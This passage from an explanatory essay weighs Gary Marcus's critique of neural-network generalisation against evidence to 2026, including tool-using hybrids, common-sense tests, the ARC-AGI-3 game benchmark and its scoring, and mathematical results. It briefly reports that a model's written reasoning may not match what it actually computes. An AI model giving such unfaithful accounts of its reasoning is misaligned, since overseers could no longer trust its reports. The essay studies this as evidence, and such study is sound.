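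This undermines the idea that the training space is fixed in advance, because the problem itself becomes training data. But it works only if the problem contains enough examples to practise on, and a sentence about undersized kiwis provides none. The designer must also know which changes leave the rule intact. For example, rotating the grids would be misleading if the rule were "move everything to the top".

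Feedback is useful even without new examples. In one experiment with the card game, Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answer after a checking program responded. Reinforcement learning raised success with the new card values by 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt at each hand, and by 5.99 points when it had up to ten, for the same computing power. Some of the larger gain may come from having more tries.

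### Networks joined to search, code and proof checkers

Hybrid systems give part of the work to a conventional program, as KataGo does with its search. A language model can write code that an interpreter runs, or a proof that a program such as Lean checks step by step.

These programs are good at correcting mistakes in execution, such as when models lost their place in the Tower of Hanoi. A checker also makes repeated attempts much more useful, because if a model finds a valid proof only once in a hundred tries, the checker can reject the failures and keep the proof.

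Misunderstandings are harder to correct with tools such as code interpreters, proof checkers and search. If a model wrongly decides to subtract the undersized kiwis, an interpreter will still return 185. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. KataGo's search relied on the network's judgement of positions, so it did not protect the program from most ring attacks.

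A model may also fail to use a tool it has. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and its movable pieces, but most often supplied impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The page had loaded a chess library that could have detected this. Claude Code, a programming assistant, kept trying the same approach despite repeated feedback. The researchers expect later models to fix this particular failure.

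Marcus sees the success of hybrids as support for his 2018 recommendations. If larger networks had been as reliable as an interpreter, companies would have had less reason to build so much software around them.

His opponents can reply that using a tool is itself a skill that networks can learn. The interpreter only runs the program. The network has to understand the question, choose a method and write the code, and it learned to do all this through ordinary training. People also use paper and calculators, and we don't conclude from this that their understanding of arithmetic is superficial.

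Both sides can be right because they defend different claims. Marcus's advice to combine networks with symbolic programs has held up well. Hybrids give much less support to his explanation that networks learn only what holds near their examples. If a network writes a correct program for a problem unlike any it has seen, the interpreter executes the program exactly, but the network had to generalise to choose it. Researchers could measure each part's contribution by removing the tools to see how much performance falls, then counting how often the model chooses the right method, even if it makes mistakes carrying it out.

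### Missing training signals

Sutskever no longer expects an easy solution. In 2025 he said that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing", according to The Yale Review. This is compatible with his earlier claim that prediction teaches networks about the world, since a model could learn real structure and still need far more examples than a person does. His remark is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because he was one of the leading advocates of scale.

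Mineault and colleagues attribute the uneven abilities of current models to gaps in their training data. Text records what people concluded much more often than how they noticed a mistake, changed their approach or decided that a task was beyond them. The researchers call these poorly recorded mental processes "cognitive dark matter". If they are right, adding more text of the usual kind will improve models only slowly in these areas.

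They find some support in how models cope with longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length t₅₀ at which a model succeeds half the time. Mineault and colleagues describe the chance of success on a task of length t by a curve equivalent to

0.5^((t / t₅₀)ᵏ)

If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, k is 1. A smaller k means that success declines more slowly on very long tasks, as it would for someone who notices mistakes and recovers from them. The researchers estimate k at about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. On a task four times as long as t₅₀, these values give success rates of about 17% and 32%, compared with 6% when k is 1.

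From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, t₅₀ grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while k hardly changed. This resembles how image models moved along their line, because the models became much more capable but their success rate still fell in the same pattern as tasks got longer. The estimate of k for people is rough, since the researchers derived it from only two points on the curve. It also doesn't measure overall ability. The people in that data succeeded half the time on tasks of about 90 minutes, compared with 16 hours for Mythos.

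Mineault and colleagues propose three kinds of data to supply what is missing. The first would come from mathematical models of how people make decisions, fitted to large behavioural experiments. The second would be recordings of people's eye movements or spoken thoughts as they work, and the third would be recordings of brain activity during complex tasks. Training on brain recordings has already improved networks in some small studies, but large datasets for abilities such as changing strategy do not yet exist.

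The proposal has the same weakness as other explanations based on data, which is that almost any failure can be attributed to something missing from the training set. Researchers could test it by training one model on such recordings and an otherwise identical model on the same amount of ordinary data, then comparing them on tasks that neither had practised. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. Sutskever's remark raises a harder problem, which is that people learn from very little data. Mineault and colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours.

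## Performance on open-ended and unfamiliar problems

Mineault and colleagues argue that text seldom records how people notice mistakes or change course. If they are right, language models should struggle most with problems for which nobody has written down a method. Marcus used such problems in 2018 as his examples of open-ended inference, and wrote that no deep learning system could draw such inferences "with anything like human-level accuracy".

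### Marcus's everyday questions

For some of the inferences Marcus had in mind, a reader combines several sentences of a text or works out a character's unstated intentions from a conversation. Grammar also matters, because "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" lead to different conclusions about what will happen next.

Others need no text. Marcus asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son Prince George, in addition to the questions about the polyester salad and the carrot. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used these questions in a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning.

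Chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, but a correct answer to one of these particular questions would prove little, because they have been in print for a decade and a model may have already learned the answers. One question is also out of date because Prince George is now a teenager.

Another of Marcus's examples is easier to make new versions of. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and pointed out that a person can then say at once whether a friend has one. He wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. Language models have something like this mechanism, because they can use a definition in the prompt without any change to their weights. But they don't always do so reliably. In the card game that Chu and colleagues studied, even the better of the two trained models usually failed when the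 prompt gave some cards new values.

### Winograd schemas and questions that need two facts

For years, Winograd schemas were the best-known test of unstated knowledge. A typical one reads: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer but not the grammar. These paired sentences were supposed to defeat any system that lacked common sense, because always choosing the first noun would get exactly half of the sentences right.

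By about 2019, language models were solving roughly nine in ten Winograd schemas. This did little to settle whether they had learned more than superficial patterns, partly because the sentences and their answers were on the web. Some of the sentences also gave the answer away through word associations, as the hypotheses in SNLI did. The format itself is a more basic problem. A Winograd schema identifies the pronoun to interpret and gives two candidate answers, whereas in an open-ended problem the reader has to notice that some knowledge is missing and work out what it is.

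Questions meant to require two facts have a similar weakness. To say where a film's director was born, a system is supposed to find the director's name in one paragraph and the birthplace in another. But if only one paragraph mentions a birthplace, the system can skip the first step. Min, Wallace and colleagues showed in 2019 that a system reading each paragraph separately did about as well on HotpotQA, a large set of such questions, as systems designed to combine paragraphs. A high score on HotpotQA therefore didn't show whether a system could combine facts.

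The activity swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model can combine two facts, although the model also used a direct association. A cleaner test would use pairs of facts that never occur together in the training text. It would also forbid written steps, because a model that can first write "Dallas is in Texas" only has to look up one fact at a time.

### Walking to the repair shop

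Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) contrasts this with the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier, where systems from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six problems correctly.

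The advice is a clear example of the weakness Marcus described. The answer depends on a fact the question leaves out, that the car must be present to be repaired. The short distance is also a strong distractor. Walking is nearly always the sensible way to travel 50 metres, so a rule linking short distances with walking would fit almost every similar question in the training text and could rarely fail in use.

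Still, this is an anecdote, and Metz doesn't say how many chatbots Weeraman tried or how often each one made the mistake. He adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared. Developers can also train a model on a question once it becomes famous, which corrects the model's answer to that question but doesn't necessarily fix the underlying weakness.

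A fairer test would use many new questions in pairs, as HANS did for entailment. Both questions in a pair might ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby repair shop, with the first about getting the car repaired and the second about paying a bill. A model that relied only on distance would get the first wrong, and a model that had learned to treat every such question as a trick would get the second wrong.

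### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that familiar knowledge would not help the player. Chollet, a leading sceptic, co-founded the foundation, and the benchmark is meant to expose the weakness he believes in. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

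The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to draw only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

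The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should be of limited use.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that every person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

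### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a system that blindly tries everything may eventually win without understanding the game. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the AI system used. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level and takes the one at or just above the middle. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the foundation stops a system at about five times the human number, to limit the cost.

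Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15. A system that completes only the first level of every such game, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 0.25 on that level and 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%, in total.

No model came near even that when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best first score, 0.37%. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten people. The foundation later changed the baseline and revised the scores, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

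Because of the squaring, a low score can mean either that a system failed or that it won slowly. But scores this low leave little doubt that the models rarely got past the opening level.

### A new game mistaken for Breakout

In May, ARC Prize examined the reasoning that two models wrote while playing its games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by the models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers first wrote down a correct strategy for each public game. Programming assistants then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

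The most common failure was recognizing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the picture in the corner.

The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Pong and CoinRun. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as writing that a game about combining keys might be "more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". In the original Breakout tests, an agent had failed to recognise a game it knew after small changes, whereas GPT-5.5 saw Breakout in a different game that looked like it. Both errors fit Marcus's description, since the systems relied on appearance.

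In the third failure, early success hid a misunderstanding. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this theory to work, so winning did not show that the theory was right. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, and the model turned its theory into another wrong rule and never recovered.

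These explanations may be unreliable. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so the foundation used a special mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking. The maze experiments and Claude's account of how it adds numbers also showed that a model's written reasoning may not match what it computes. The poor moves are stronger evidence than the written reasoning.

### What the models were allowed to remember

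OpenAI offered another explanation in July. The foundation's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each screen had 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens.

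OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

A person who forgot their plan after every move would play badly too, so this illustrates Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. Forgetting may also explain why, in the May analysis, GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then drifted on to others. Nobody has rerun that analysis with the reasoning retained, so this remains a guess.

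Chollet accepted much of the objection. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes settings that any customer can use for any task, which he considers fair, from software built for this test. The article compares OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the harder hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games with the official harness.

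The form of the input may also matter, since people see a picture while the models receive each screen as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, determines performance on the test, whereas the foundation had argued the reverse. A harness that researchers at Duke University had tailored to a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, although the model was still reading the same kind of text. The text format therefore doesn't make success impossible, but a tailored harness may do some of the perceiving for the model. The benefit did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

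### From half a percent to nearly all

Scores rose faster than either side of the argument had reason to expect. The table shows commercial models' results on the 55 hidden games. The Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | When (2026) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 |
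| GPT-5.5 | by May | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 September | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 3 September | 99.9 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the last two rows. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended. By November, according to the Infobae column, the best score under a minimal harness had reached 81.2%.

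On the Standard harness, without the missing memory, Astra's score rose from 38.6% with medium reasoning effort to 62.7% with the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, which let the model remember, it scored at least 98.4% at all of these settings. More reasoning partly made up for the lack of memory, but was hardly needed when the model had it. The foundation also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

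Memory alone can't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with its memory restored, even though it was playing the easier games. The foundation considers Astra a "noticeable step-function change", but it still says, as it did in advance, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

This result is the hardest so far to reconcile with Chollet's claim that success depends entirely on familiarity. The best models failed at these simple but new problems in March, as he would expect, but in September a model solved nearly all of them, usually in fewer moves than a person.

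### How new were the games?

A defender of the claim can reply that the games were no longer so new. Only a small group had seen the hidden games, but the format had been public since March, so a developer could generate thousands of games in the same style and reward a model for winning them.

Something similar had probably happened with the two earlier versions of the test, which consist of puzzles about coloured grids. Models receive the colours as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes Gemini 3 correctly calling 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" while solving one puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. Gemini 3 had evidently been trained on such puzzles. The paper suggests that developers, deliberately or not, may have covered the range of possible puzzles so densely in training that models needed little adaptation to solve new ones. By July, Claude Opus 5 was scoring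 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

The new games provide some evidence of the same thing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also reports results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

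Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. The results come from one person's collection, and the newer model's worse performance on a single game could be due to chance. The Decoder also reports the foundation's view that Opus 5 simply reasons better. Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before.

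Both explanations could be true, since the model might have learned to reason about these games by practising on similar ones. Even if practice alone explains its performance, the model had learned something that applied to games it had never seen, whose mechanics the designers had tried to keep distinct from those of the public games. This is much broader generalisation than Marcus described in 1997, when a network could not copy an odd number.

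### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem is new in a stricter sense than any game, because the training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. Solving one should therefore count heavily against the stronger version of Marcus's claim.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's "general-purpose reasoning model" solved a famous open problem in one shot in May 2026. The model was not built specifically for mathematics, and it did not need a mathematician to steer it through many attempts.

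The Riemann hypothesis proof from November is the most firmly verified result, but humans guided the work, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which would be stronger evidence of that but is less well verified. The conjecture says that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops passes along every line exactly twice. A proof would be a major theorem, but OpenAI mentions the result only in passing, in an article about game scores, and a company's statement about its own model is not an independent check.

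A defender of the claim can still respond to a verified proof, because a proof can be new as a whole even if every step uses a method that mathematicians have published many times. The transformers that Nadgir and colleagues trained similarly joined familiar edges into paths that were not in their training data. If the model's proofs are of this kind, the model has generalised to new combinations but not to new methods. To find out, mathematicians would have to judge whether a proof contains an idea that the literature lacks, and they might well disagree.

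Successes also provide little evidence of how often models fail. A problem that a model solved in one attempt may be one of hundreds that the developers tried, and developers have little reason to announce the rest. Researchers could measure the success rate on a fixed list of open problems published before anyone runs a model on it.

### Work that no program can mark

Wrong answers in mathematics eventually come to light, but much of what people do gives no such signal. Metz reports that reinforcement learning works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences, where good work is harder to define. Even in programming, he writes, systems produce code quickly but are not that good at understanding how each piece fits into a larger application. Testing whether code runs is easier than testing whether it belongs in the application.

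Opinions of the newest models differ from their scores in a similar way. In December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one experienced user's impression, but people have to rely on such evidence when there is no score.

Models' performance is hard to compare fairly between fields where a program can mark the answers and fields where none can. Automatic marking lets developers train models on the answers and lets outsiders verify the results. Without it, models get less useful practice, and good performance is harder to prove. Some of their apparent weakness in fields without automatic marking may therefore be due to poor measurement.

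### Novelty or the lack of a checker

If Marcus's explanation is right, models should succeed less often as problems become less familiar. A rival explanation is that success depends on whether a program can check the answers. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, which are as unfamiliar as a problem can be, but have made mistakes on questions about cars, repair shops and short walks, which are among the most familiar subjects in the training text. The rival explanation accounts for this contrast much better.

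*ARC-AGI-3* gives a version of the rival explanation. Reasoning models do well in a field if they already know a lot about it and if training gives them exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The paper argues that this is strange, because people's ability to reason is not tied to a field in the same way. It concludes that models are still limited to what their training covers, which is now "task-specific reasoning chains" instead of answers.

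However, a checker alone does not ensure good performance. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 indicates when a player has completed a level, yet GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Astra scored 99.9%. The two Witness games that Opus 5 handled so differently also come from the same collection, but one had more familiar rules than the other. That comparison supports Marcus's position, although it covers only two games.

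The repair shop question also has a right answer, and anyone could mark it. But developers lack a supply of such questions that covers all the facts people leave unsaid, because nobody can list those facts. The useful distinction may therefore be between fields where developers can generate endless practice questions and mark them reliably, and fields where they can't. Which group a field falls into depends as much on money and ingenuity as on the nature of the problem. The foundation itself expects investment to decide which fields come next.

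If networks struggle with open-ended problems because those problems are unfamiliar, Marcus was right about the cause, and the successes of 2026 came from training that made more problems familiar. Networks would then still struggle with any problem that required an unfamiliar method, even if a program could check the answer. If they struggle because they lack practice with a checker, the limit lies in the training signal rather than in how networks generalise. Open-ended inference would still be weak, but for a different reason from the one that made an Atari agent fail when its paddle moved. Marcus would then be wrong to attribute the weaknesses to a single cause, although his list of them might still be accurate.

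To separate the two, researchers need problems that a program can mark but that no developer has practised on. ARC-AGI-3 briefly met this description after its release, when every model failed, but the harness was discarding their plans. The foundation behind it is now considering what its next test should measure. The first scores on a new format, from models that can keep their reasoning, would be far more informative than another near-perfect score on the present one.
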